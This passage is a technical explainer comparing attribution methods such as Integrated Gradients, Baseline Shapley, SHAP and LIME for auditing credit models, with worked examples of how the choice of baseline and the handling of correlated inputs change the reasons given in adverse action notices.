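Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley assign the same attribution to late payments, and both assign card use the 1.5 from its own term. They differ only in how they divide the 1.5 that card use and inquiries produce together. Baseline Shapley divides it equally, while Integrated Gradients assigns 1 to card use and 0.5 to inquiries.

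The square in u²·q causes the difference. Along the straight line, a 1% rise in card use increases this term by about 2%, and a 1% rise in inquiries by 1%, so card use gets two thirds of the credit. Baseline Shapley evaluates card use only at 0 and 1, where squaring changes nothing. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) derives formulas for both methods on terms of this kind. It also shows that the methods agree when the effects of the inputs add up, as on a scorecard, and when the model multiplies inputs together without squaring them.

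The choice between these divisions can change an adverse action notice. If the applicant had five inquiries instead of three, the score gap would be 5. Baseline Shapley would give 2.75 to card use, 1 to late payments and 1.25 to inquiries, while Integrated Gradients would give about 3.17, 1 and 0.83. The second reason on the notice would be inquiries under Baseline Shapley and late payments under Integrated Gradients.

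Other functions produce larger differences. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, but Baseline Shapley gives each input 0.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi use a similar example with values of 5 and 1 and report Baseline Shapley attributions of 2.5 and −1.5. This is a mistake, since their formula gives 0.5 each.)

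An auditor can avoid some of this ambiguity by reporting joint effects separately. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) defines an interaction value for each pair of inputs. In the example, the whole joint effect is assigned to the pair of card use and inquiries, and none to inquiries alone. This shows that inquiries raised the score only because the card was full, which neither list of three numbers shows. With thirty inputs, though, there are 435 pairs to report.

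### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. SHAP software usually compares the applicant with many reference records instead of one and averages the results. The attributions then add up to the applicant's score minus the average score of the reference records. Choosing the reference records is separate from deciding whether to respect correlations between inputs when filling in absent ones.

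When there are too many combinations to score, the simplest solution is to sample orders at random and average the changes in score. Each order takes one new score per input, so 1,000 orders for a model with 30 inputs and one reference record take about 30,000 scores.

Kernel SHAP estimates all the values together. It samples combinations of present and absent inputs, scores them, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which inputs are present. The coefficients are the attributions. They equal Shapley values if the fit includes every combination and gives each one this weight:

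(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

Here k is the number of inputs present and C(n, k) is the number of combinations of that size. The weights are larger when almost all or almost none of the inputs are present. With ten inputs, a combination with one present has 70 times the weight of a combination with five. The weight is infinite when all or none are present, so the fitted model must match the applicant's score and the baseline score exactly. In the example, the other six combinations all have a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives 2.25, 1 and 0.75 as before.

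Some types of model allow faster methods. If the inputs to a linear model are independent, each attribution is the input's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Deep SHAP passes attributions backwards through a neural network layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that its results can depend on how the network arranges a calculation. If a network multiplies three inputs by first multiplying two of them, Deep SHAP can give each of those two a quarter of the total attribution and give the third input half, even though all three play the same role.

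### Trees and neural networks

Integrated Gradients suits neural networks because their scores usually change without jumps. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which is zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has a corner at zero, but a single corner doesn't affect the average gradient along the line. The example model's cap on late payments is also a corner, and the attributions still add up.

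The jumps in a tree's score are a bigger problem. Suppose the lender replaced the term 1.5u with a tree that adds 1.5 when card use is above 80%. The example applicant would still score 1. But the tree's gradient is zero on both sides of the threshold, so Integrated Gradients would miss the 1.5 it adds. Card use would get 1 instead of 2.5, and the attributions would add up to 2.5 instead of 4.

Merrill, Ward and colleagues at ZestFinance, a company that sells lending software, extended Integrated Gradients to the mixtures of models used in financial services in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019). Feng and colleagues, of Wells Fargo's model risk group, reply that this extension just uses Baseline Shapley where a model's output jumps. They recommend Baseline Shapley as the more general method because lenders use tree models so widely. That wide use is a good reason to make it the default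 for credit audits.

Lundberg and colleagues developed Tree SHAP for tree-based models, which avoids scoring each combination of inputs separately. It works down each tree once, tracking what proportion of all combinations would reach each leaf and how many inputs those combinations include. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each input. In their test, a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 inputs took 0.08 seconds to explain.

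Tree SHAP's original version can give different attributions for two trees with identical predictions, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), the same input gets a positive attribution in one tree and a negative one in the other. This happens because, when an input is absent, the original version follows both branches of every split on that input and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. These shares depend on how the tree arranges its splits as well as on its predictions. Auditors can avoid this problem by using the version that fills in absent inputs from a fixed set of reference records, and the audit report should name the version used.

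### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate a complex one near a single record. LIME generates records similar to the applicant's, scores them with the complex model, gives more weight to the closest ones and fits a linear model to the scores. It usually adds a penalty to limit the number of features in the linear model. The coefficients are the attributions. Like Kernel SHAP, LIME needs only query access.

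The result depends on how LIME generates and weights the records. Suppose it uses the eight combinations from the Baseline Shapley calculation, divides a record's weight by four for each entry that comes from the baseline, and applies no penalty. The best fit then gives 2.7 to card use, 1 to late payments and 1.2 to inquiries, so inquiries now rank above late payments. The three values add up to 4.9 rather than 4, and the linear model predicts a score of 0.94 for the applicant instead of 1.

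If LIME instead generated neighbours with three, four or five late payments, late payments would get an attribution of zero, because the score is flat over that range. Lundberg and Lee showed that Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME with different weights and no penalty, and that LIME's usual settings don't produce Shapley values. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that random sampling makes the explanation uncertain. An auditor who receives a LIME explanation from a lender should ask for the settings and run LIME several times.

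| Method | Card use | Late payments | Inquiries | Total | Cost for one applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | not meaningful | one gradient |
| Gradient times input | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | one gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | one gradient per step |
| Baseline Shapley | 2.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 2ⁿ scores if exact |
| LIME, with the weights above | 2.7 | 1 | 1.2 | 4.9 | one score per sampled record |

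### Newer gradient methods for tabular data

Two methods from 2026 adapt gradients to tabular data such as credit files. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) modifies gradient times input using gradients from other records. It calculates the gradient for every training record, multiplies each pair of partial derivatives, and averages the products across records to form a matrix called the average gradient outer product. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains that the diagonal entries show how strongly the model responds to each input across the dataset, while the other entries show which inputs tend to have large partial derivatives together.

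To filter out noise, AGOP-IxG keeps only the K strongest patterns in this table and multiplies the applicant's gradient by what remains. It then applies gradient times input to the filtered gradient, with the average training record as the baseline.

Suppose the example model's training data contained only the clean record, whose gradient is 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the example applicant, whose gradient is 4.5, 0 and 0.5. If the method kept both patterns in the table, the applicant's filtered gradient would be about 51.2, 1.7 and 5.1. Late payments now have a nonzero value because the model responds to both card use and late payments at the clean record. But these numbers are no longer in log-odds, they depend on the units of the inputs, and the final attributions need not add up to the score gap. An auditor could use them to rank inputs measured on a common scale, but not to divide up a score.

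Reveal-IG, from *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), changes the path instead. Integrated Gradients moves each input steadily from its baseline value to the applicant's. Reveal-IG starts with each input's distribution in the data and gradually narrows it until only the applicant's value is left. It controls the pace with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In the example, the number of late payments would start as a mixture of the counts among applicants and end as four. Because the method treats each input separately, it can still combine values that rarely occur together.

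### What the properties guarantee

Researchers often defend attribution methods by proving that they have certain properties, called axioms. The table covers the main axioms. The entries for Integrated Gradients assume a model without jumps.

| Property | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | no | linear models only | yes | yes | no |
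| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes | only without a penalty |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes | not guaranteed |
| Sensitivity | no | no | yes | yes | not guaranteed |
| Zero for unused inputs | yes | yes | yes | yes | not guaranteed |

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the score gap. It doesn't guarantee that each attribution is sensible, since a method that assigned all 4 points to inquiries would also be complete.

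Linearity means that if a score is a weighted sum of several models' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of those models' attributions. An auditor can therefore explain an ensemble one model at a time. But they can't convert each log-odds attribution into a probability separately, because probability isn't a linear function of log-odds.

A method has the symmetry property if it gives equal attributions to two inputs that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values in both records. Symmetry doesn't determine how to divide u²·q, because swapping card use and inquiries changes the score. It also has nothing to do with whether the model treats people equally.

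Sensitivity requires that if two records differ in only one input and have different scores, the method gives that input a nonzero attribution. The gradient fails this requirement. Someone who matches the example applicant but has no late payments scores 0 instead of 1, yet the gradient gives late payments an attribution of zero. Sarpong and Commey credit LIME with sensitivity in their comparison, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LIME may sample only the flat part of the function, as in the example with three to five late payments. A method that satisfies sensitivity can still give a large attribution to an input that couldn't change the decision by itself.

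An input that the model never uses gets an attribution of zero from all these methods except possibly LIME. But an auditor can't conclude from one applicant's zero that the model ignores an input. For example, inquiries get zero for anyone with no card balance, although the model uses them for other people.

Shapley values are also consistent, meaning that an input's attribution can't fall if the model changes so that the input has a larger effect in every combination. Lundberg and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives patients a risk of 80 if they have both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. A second model is the same but adds 10 for a cough. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, Shapley values for a patient with both symptoms give the cough 30 points in the first model and 35 in the second. Saabas, an older method for trees, gives it 40 in the first but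 only 25 in the second, because the second tree splits on the cough first.

Lundberg and Lee claimed that only Shapley values combine completeness, consistency and zero attribution for absent inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample, since a method that always switches inputs in the same order also has all three properties. In the example, switching card use, then late payments, then inquiries would give them attributions of 1.5, 1 and 1.5. The proof must also assume symmetry and a given way of filling in absent inputs.

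Sundararajan and Najmi also identified properties that separate the two complete methods. Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if raising an input never lowers the score, raising it never lowers its attribution. Integrated Gradients can violate this. In the example where the score is the smaller of two inputs, raising the first from 1 to 4 while the second stays at 3 raises the score from 1 to 3, but the first input's Integrated Gradients attribution falls from 1 to 0. Its Baseline Shapley attribution rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

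Integrated Gradients instead has proportionality: if the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the inputs. For example, if the score is the cube of the sum and the inputs are 5 and 1, Integrated Gradients attributes 180 and 36 to them, while Baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46. For adverse action notices, demand monotonicity seems more useful, since it would be hard to justify giving an applicant's late payments less of the blame because there were more of them.

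### Steps, samples and checking the sum

Software usually approximates Integrated Gradients by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the total attribution with the score gap and adding steps if the two don't match. The next table applies their formula, which takes the gradient at the end of each step, to the example applicant. The calculation treats the slope at exactly two late payments as zero.

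| Steps | Card use | Late payments | Inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.655 | 0.8 | 0.578 | 4.033 |
| 100 | 2.515 | 0.98 | 0.508 | 4.003 |
| Exact | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

Using one step gives the same result as gradient times input. With ten steps, the total is within 1% of the gap, but the attribution to late payments is 20% too low. The other two attributions are too high, so the errors nearly cancel. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for smooth models, the mismatch in the total equals the numerical error in the integral for the whole score. Comparing the total with the gap is therefore a good check on the total, but not on each input's attribution.

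A larger model shows a similar pattern. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides an image classifier's output among thousands of routes through the network. At eight steps, the error in the total was already below 1% of the output difference. For the vast majority of images, the routes with the largest contributions at 64 steps overlapped by more than 90% with those at 512 steps.

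A better test is to double the number of steps until the individual attributions and their order stop changing. The number needed can vary even within one project. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's outputs, used 512 points for 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step instead of the end can also help. In the example, ten steps then give 2.498, 1 and 0.499.

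The sum cannot show whether sampled Shapley values are accurate. Every order starts at the baseline and ends at the applicant, so its changes add up to exactly 4, however few orders the auditor samples. Kernel SHAP also forces the total to match. The auditor needs to measure how much the individual attributions vary from one sample to another.

In the example, inquiries get 0 or 1.5 in each order, with equal probability. The standard error of their average is about 0.24 with 10 random orders, 0.075 with 100 and 0.024 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. With 10 orders, there is a 17% chance that inquiries will appear to matter more than late payments. Pairing each order with its reverse can be much more efficient. In this model, a single pair gives the exact answer, because card use comes before inquiries in one order and after them in the other.

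No sample size is enough for every model. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that when the inputs' effects add up, Kernel SHAP is exact once the sampled combinations vary enough to separate those effects. Models with strong joint effects need more combinations. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, proposes sampling each combination at most once and estimating the remaining uncertainty by resampling. A simpler approach is to repeat the calculation with different random seeds. If the fourth and fifth reasons for a refusal swap places between runs, the sample is too small to decide which one belongs in the notice.

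If the total doesn't match the gap and more steps don't help, the software is probably explaining a different output or using a different baseline. If it explains the probability of default instead of the log-odds, the example applicant's attributions will add up to about 0.68. If its preset baseline is the average applicant, the total will match a different gap. The model may also contain trees or rounding, which create jumps that gradients miss. The auditor should score both the applicant and the baseline with the same code that produced the attributions, and find the cause before interpreting any of the numbers.

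## Choosing the baseline

An attribution depends on whom the auditor compares the applicant with. With the clean record as the baseline, Baseline Shapley attributed 2.25 to the example applicant's card use, 1 to late payments and 0.75 to inquiries. The auditor could instead use someone the lender only just approved, with a full card, no late payments and one inquiry. This record scores −1, the highest score the lender accepts, so the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline's shrinks from 4 to 2. Late payments now get 1, the two extra inquiries get 1, and card use gets 0 because both people have full cards. Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers.

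Card use has gone from the main reason for the refusal to no reason, although the model, the applicant and the method are the same. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this to findings in social science that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that didn't happen. "Why did the lender refuse me?" could mean "rather than approve me", "rather than give me a perfect score" or "when it accepts most people". The software uses its default reference records unless someone chooses others, and Merrick and Taly (2019) conclude in *The Explanation Game* that whoever wants the explanation should choose the records deliberately, to fit the contrast they have in mind.

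### A record of zeros

Zero is the easiest baseline to set. For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero and no information, such as all-zero word vectors for a text model. For image models, researchers often use a black image.

A credit file has no equivalent of the black picture used as a baseline for image models, because zero can be the best possible value, as with late payments, or the worst, as with months of credit history. As *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out, an input at or near zero gets almost no attribution when the baseline is zero. If a lender refused someone because they had no credit history, a zero baseline would leave that reason out of the explanation.

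Data preparation can also change what zero means. Modellers often centre the inputs to a neural network, so that zero stands for the average value. An auditor who then sets the baseline to zero is comparing the applicant with an average person, perhaps without noticing.

Tests on tabular data give little support to zero as a default. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tried common baselines with four attribution methods and found that the choice could dramatically change how useful the attributions were for telling records apart. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a zero baseline than with the minimum value of each input. But both baselines often performed close to random guessing, and the paper warns that nobody can know the right baseline in advance without detailed knowledge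 of the data and the model.

An early credit study, *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018), tried a neutral baseline instead. It trained a neural network on home equity applications released by FICO and explained the predictions with LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for the baseline and passes the differences back to the inputs. Credit lending offered no obvious baseline, so the study used a record for which the network's two outcomes were equally likely. It compared the explanations with the weights of a logistic regression. Integrated Gradients found all seven of the regression's top inputs and DeepLIFT found six. These results made gradient methods look plausible for credit, but the regression is a different model, so agreement with it can't show that the attributions described the network correctly.

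A baseline with a 50% default probability isn't neutral for a lender, either. The example lender would refuse a person with that probability, who has a full card, three inquiries and no late payments. If that person's record is the baseline, the example applicant's late payments get an attribution of 1 and every other feature gets 0. These attributions explain why the applicant scored worse than another refused person, which people rarely want to know.

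### Points lost from the maximum

Lenders who use scorecards already choose a baseline, even if they don't call it one. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes "points below maximum" as an industry-standard way to select reasons. This method uses the best possible record as its baseline. For each input to a logistic regression, the lender takes the difference between the applicant's value and the value that earns the most points, and multiplies it by the input's coefficient. The inputs with the largest losses become the reasons.

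Boardman, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Gradients is a Nonlinear Generalization of the Industry Standard Approach*, extend this practice to neural networks. In a linear model, the partial derivative for input i is a constant, βᵢ, so its average along any line is also βᵢ. The Integrated Gradients formula then reduces to

IGᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

which is the number of points lost when x′ is the best possible record. Baseline Shapley reduces to the same expression, because the two methods agree whenever the effects of the inputs add up, as Feng and colleagues showed. A lender that replaces its scorecard with a neural network can therefore keep its old baseline and still choose either method.

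The best record may be harder to identify. In the example model, someone with no card balance, no late payments and three inquiries also gets the best possible score, −3. With this record as the baseline, the attributions are 3 for card use, 1 for late payments and 0 for inquiries. The gap is 4, as it was for the clean record, but inquiries are no longer among the reasons.

In other models, raising an input may help some applicants and hurt others, so no single value is best for everyone. The credit bureau Equifax avoids this problem in its NeuroDecision networks by making each input push the score in the same direction for every applicant, which makes the best record easier to define. McBurnett and colleagues report that networks without this constraint gave consumers nonsensical reasons, but they work for Equifax and were comparing those networks with its product.

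The best record is a suitable baseline for explaining why a score isn't higher. *Did You Know*, a page from the credit-scoring company VantageScore, explains that anyone without a perfect score receives reasons, even someone with 825 out of 850. This baseline fits the FCRA's list of factors that lowered a credit score, and it helps people who want to improve theirs.

This baseline is less suitable for explaining a refusal, because approved applicants lose points too. If most of them are also close to their credit card limits, card use can top a refused applicant's list of factors even though it doesn't distinguish that applicant from those who got the loan.

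McBurnett and colleagues also argue that an explanation should use only the consumer's own data, which would rule out any baseline taken from other people's records. This rule is attractive because the reasons given to a person would not change when the pool of applicants changes, but it is stricter than US law.

### The comparison groups in Regulation B

The CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit scoring system, both of which compare the applicant with other applicants. A creditor can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to those of either one. The CFPB's sample refusal letter also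 describes the reasons as areas where the applicant did not score well "compared with other applicants".

The two groups can produce different reasons even on a simple scorecard. Suppose the example lender used one that subtracts 1.5 from the score for a full card, 0.5 for each of the first two late payments, and 0.5 for each inquiry whatever the card balance. The averages below are made up.

| | Card use | Late payments | Inquiries |
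|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's loss from the maximum | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Average loss, applicants just past the cutoff | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average loss, all applicants | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Applicant's extra loss compared with those just past the cutoff | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Applicant's extra loss compared with all applicants | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

A letter with room for two reasons would list inquiries and late payments if the lender compared the applicant with people just past the cutoff, but inquiries and card use if it compared the applicant with all applicants. The commentary allows both comparisons. An auditor therefore can't reject either letter for using the wrong group, but can check that the lender uses the same group for everyone.

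On a scorecard, each extra loss in the table equals the applicant's average attribution when each member of the group is used as the baseline. The commentary assumes that every factor has its own score, which isn't true of models with joint effects. Averaging attributions over a group of reference records makes the same comparison possible for those models.

### The average applicant

An auditor can compare someone with the average applicant in two ways, which can give different results. The first is to average each feature across all applicants and use the resulting record as the baseline. The second, which SHAP software usually follows, is to use many real records as baselines, one at a time, and average the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi call this second method Random Baseline Shapley.

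Suppose half the lender's applicants have clean records, and the other half have four late payments and zeros elsewhere. The averaged record has two late payments, which raise the score as much as four do. With this baseline, the example applicant's late payments get an attribution of 0, although half the applicants have none. If the auditor instead compares the applicant with each real record, late payments get 1 against half of them and 0 against the rest, for an average of 0.5. Using real records is safer because it avoids comparing the applicant with a person who may not exist.

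*FRInGe* (2026) describes attempts to make Integrated Gradients less dependent on a single baseline, including averaging the attributions over baselines drawn from the data. Averaging reduces the influence of any one record, but the auditor still has to choose which group of records to draw from. A common choice is the model's training data. In credit, these are usually records of past borrowers, which include people who later defaulted but leave out people the lender turned away.

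The average applicant may also be someone the lender would refuse. For example, the typical applicant to a subprime lender might have a full card, no late payments and four inquiries. The example model gives this record a score of 0.5, well above the cutoff. With this record as the baseline, the example applicant's late payments and inquiries get attributions of 1 and −0.5, as if having three inquiries had helped. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, note that such an attribution may help a model's developers but gives a refused applicant little guidance.

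Using a sample of all applicants as the baseline lets an auditor compare attributions between people or groups, because the baseline is the same for everyone.

### Approved applicants

When a lender refuses an applicant, the natural baseline is someone it approved. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair et al., 2022) builds its method for adverse action notices on this comparison. Nair and colleagues worked at Wells Fargo, which later applied to patent the method.

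The lender first groups related inputs into factors it can name in a letter, so several measures of credit history might form one factor. It then picks a reference record that the model would approve, uses Baseline Shapley to divide the gap between the reference score and the applicant's score among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest contributions. Nair and colleagues point out that methods like LIME, which fit a linear model near the applicant, can fail here because the refused and approved records may be far apart.

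The baseline can be chosen in several ways. It can be, for example, a profile built from percentiles or the point on the decision boundary closest to the refused applicant. In one case study, the lender refuses anyone with a default probability above 25%. The baseline there has a favourable value, at the 75th percentile, on every predictor, and its default probability is only 1.6%.

The reference applicant has a very strong record, with log-odds of default of about −4.12, compared with about −1.10 at the cutoff. Someone the lender narrowly refused, with a default probability of 30%, would be at −0.85. About 92% of the gap between this person and the reference lies on the approved side of the cutoff, so the attributions would mostly concern differences that don't matter for approval. The reference may also resemble hardly any applicants. With ten unrelated predictors, only about one applicant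 in a million would do at least as well as the reference on all of them.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses this procedure as a case study and argues for a reference close to the cutoff. An adverse action notice explains why the lender refused someone rather than approving them, and is meant partly to show people where they fell short. The commentary's comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing mark also supports this choice. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, though their illustration uses a stronger one.

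This argument is convincing for refusals. However, many different records lie just past the cutoff, and the auditor still has to choose among them.

### Just past the cutoff

The next table compares the example applicant with four people whom the lender would narrowly approve, using Baseline Shapley.

| Approved record | Score | Card use | Late payments | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full card, no late payments, 1 inquiry | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
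| Card 85% used, no late payments, 2 inquiries | −1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Full card, 1 late payment, no inquiries | −1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Card 45% used, 4 late payments, 3 inquiries | −1.02 | 2.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −1.01 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Each input ranks first against at least one of these people. All four have almost the same score, so the rankings differ because different combinations of input values produced it. Averaging the four comparisons makes the three inputs look about equally important, though they aren't in any single comparison. An auditor who averages over a group should therefore also report how often each input ranks first.

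In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured this problem on simulated data. They grouped the inputs to a boosted-tree model into six blocks, such as delinquency and revolving credit (mainly credit cards). They compared each refused applicant with 50 observed applicants from a band just past the cutoff and averaged the Baseline Shapley values. Six blocks have 64 combinations, so calculating the values exactly took only about 3,200 model runs per refused applicant.

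They then changed how they selected the 50 references, but still took them from the passing band. For one simulated applicant, the leading factor moved from delinquency to revolving credit. The leading factor changed for 32% of all refusals.

Because the data were simulated, the researchers could also measure the effect of the fitted model's errors by comparing it with the true model. The two models gave different main reasons for 6.8% of refusals. Changing the references altered the main reason nearly five times as often. These figures come from one simulation, but both sets of references were defensible, and Sudjianto and Burakov stress that nothing in the Shapley formula favours either set. A lender could spend a great deal on a more accurate model and still give many people a different main reason by changing the references, which few would think to review.

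The passing band in their method has a fixed width in calibrated log-odds, so recalibrating the model can change who falls within it. A lender that wants to reproduce a notice later needs to keep the reference records as well as the rule for selecting them.

The lender also can't calculate a block's value by adding up the attributions of its individual inputs, such as those from Tree SHAP. Suppose three inputs change the score by 6, but only when all three switch, and two of them belong to the same block. Calculated separately, each input's Shapley value is 2, so the block's two inputs total 4. If those two inputs switch together as a block, the block's value is 3. Even when its value is calculated correctly, a block such as "revolving credit" may be too broad to name in a letter.

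### The nearest approved point

The baseline can be limited to the approved people most similar to the applicant. Counterfactual SHAP, a method from Albini and colleagues, finds the 100 nearest training records that the model would approve, measuring distance by how far apart two people rank on each input. It then averages Shapley values over these neighbours. The result shows how the applicant differs from similar people who got the loan, rather than from approved people in general.

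Albini and colleagues tested the method on boosted-tree models for three datasets, including home equity applications and Lending Club loans. For up to 4,000 refused records in each dataset, they assumed people would change only the inputs with the largest positive attributions, and measured how many percentiles each person would have to move to get a different decision. On all three datasets, explanations based on the neighbours more often required the smaller move than those based on the training set or on approved records in general.

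This is evidence for using nearby references when an applicant wants to know what to change, but the test was somewhat biased in their favour. Some of their advantage may come from the neighbours also being used to set the direction in which each person should move each input, whereas the other methods used one direction for everyone. The result also depends on an assumption about how people would respond to an explanation.

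The auditor must also choose how to define "nearest". Suppose distance is the sum of the changes in the example applicant's three entries, with card use recorded as a share from 0 to 1. The nearest approved record has card use of about 46% and the same late payments and inquiries, so card use gets the whole gap of 2. If the lender records card use as a percentage from 0 to 100, that record is about 54 units away. Two other approved records are six units away: one with no late payments and one inquiry, and one with one late payment and no inquiries. Both have the applicant's card use of 100%, so card use now gets 0. Ranking people on each input, as Albini and colleagues do, removes the effect of units but assumes that moving ten percentiles is equally hard for every input.

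If the nearest record is the baseline and differs from the applicant in only one entry, the attribution gives no more information than changing that entry and running the model again. The baseline also changes from one refused applicant to the next, so if late payments get larger attributions for women than for men, the auditor can't tell whether the cause is the applicants' own records or the records they were compared with.

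### Fixing the baseline and reporting alternatives

The auditor should start from the question and choose the baseline that matches it.

| Question | Main baseline |
|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse this person rather than approve them? | A sample of approved applicants just past the cutoff |
| Why isn't this person's score higher? | The best possible record |
| What makes this person's score unusual? | A sample of all applicants |
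| How does this person differ from similar people who got the loan? | The nearest approved applicants |
| Do the attributions differ between groups of applicants? | One fixed set of records for everyone |

The audit specification should define the baseline before the auditor sees any attributions. If the baseline is applicants just past the cutoff, the specification should give the width of the score band, the number of reference applicants and how to select them. A narrow band stays closer to the cutoff but may contain too few people. In the example, the auditor might randomly select 50 approved applicants who scored between −1.25 and −1, save their records, and check the decision log to confirm that the lender actually approved them.

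The example lender's audit specification used the clean record as the main baseline and approved applicants as the second analysis. Because the question is about a refusal, the auditor should swap the two before computing anything and record why. Comparing the applicant with the clean record is still a useful check because it shows everything that raised the applicant's score, including the full card, even though some approved applicants also have one.

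Finally, the auditor should repeat the analysis with every other reasonable baseline for the same question and report which conclusions change. For a refusal, these baselines include a wider band, a different random sample and the nearest approved applicants. Different results from a baseline suited to another question don't count as a conflict. The report can give each input's average attribution and range across the references, and the share of references for which the input ranks in the top four.

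For the example applicant, no input ranks first against all four of the narrowly approved people, so an auditor can't support a claim that any single input was the main reason. A notice that lists all three inputs avoids this problem. If a model has thirty inputs, the lender has to leave some out. The auditor can then accept the reasons that stay in the top four under every reasonable baseline, and ask the lender to justify any that make the top four under only one baseline.

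## Handling correlated inputs and proxies for protected traits

To calculate a Shapley value, an auditor scores records that combine some of the applicant's entries with entries from other people. When inputs are correlated, these combinations can be unrealistic. For example, if the auditor keeps an applicant's high income but takes the neighbourhood from an average person, the record describes someone living where people with that income rarely live. The auditor could instead fill in a neighbourhood that is typical for people with that income. Both are reasonable ways to treat the applicant's neighbourhood as absent, but they lead to different attributions.

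### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

The two answers correspond to two versions of Shapley values. Both use the formula given earlier and differ only in how they define v(S), the score when only the inputs in S are present.

Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

Here x_S is the applicant's values for the inputs in S, X_R is a randomly chosen person's values for the remaining inputs, and E is an average. The marginal (or interventional) version, introduced earlier as Random Baseline Shapley, draws the remaining inputs from the whole reference population. This keeps the correlations among them and breaks only their link with the inputs in S. The conditional (or observational) version draws them only from people who match the applicant on the inputs in S.

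Suppose a model's score is the applicant's income, f = x₁. The data also include average neighbourhood income, x₂, which the model ignores. Both inputs are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. The applicant has a value of 2 on both, so the score is 2, compared with an average of 0.

For jointly normal inputs, the expected values of the absent ones are

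E[X_R | X_S = x_S] = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

where μ stands for means and Σ for covariances. With two standardised inputs, this is just the correlation times the known value. Someone whose neighbourhood income is 2 therefore has an expected income of 1.8.

| Inputs present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 2 | 2 |
| Neighbourhood income | 0 | 1.8 |
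| Both | 2 | 2 |

In the marginal version, income adds 2 in either order, so the attributions are 2 for income and 0 for neighbourhood income. In the conditional version, income adds 2 if it comes first but only 0.2 if it comes second, for an average of 1.1. Neighbourhood income adds 1.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.9, so it gets 45% of the attribution even though the model never uses it. For a person with an income of 1 in the same neighbourhood, its share rises to 90%, because the conditional attributions are 0.1 for income and 0.9 for neighbourhood income.

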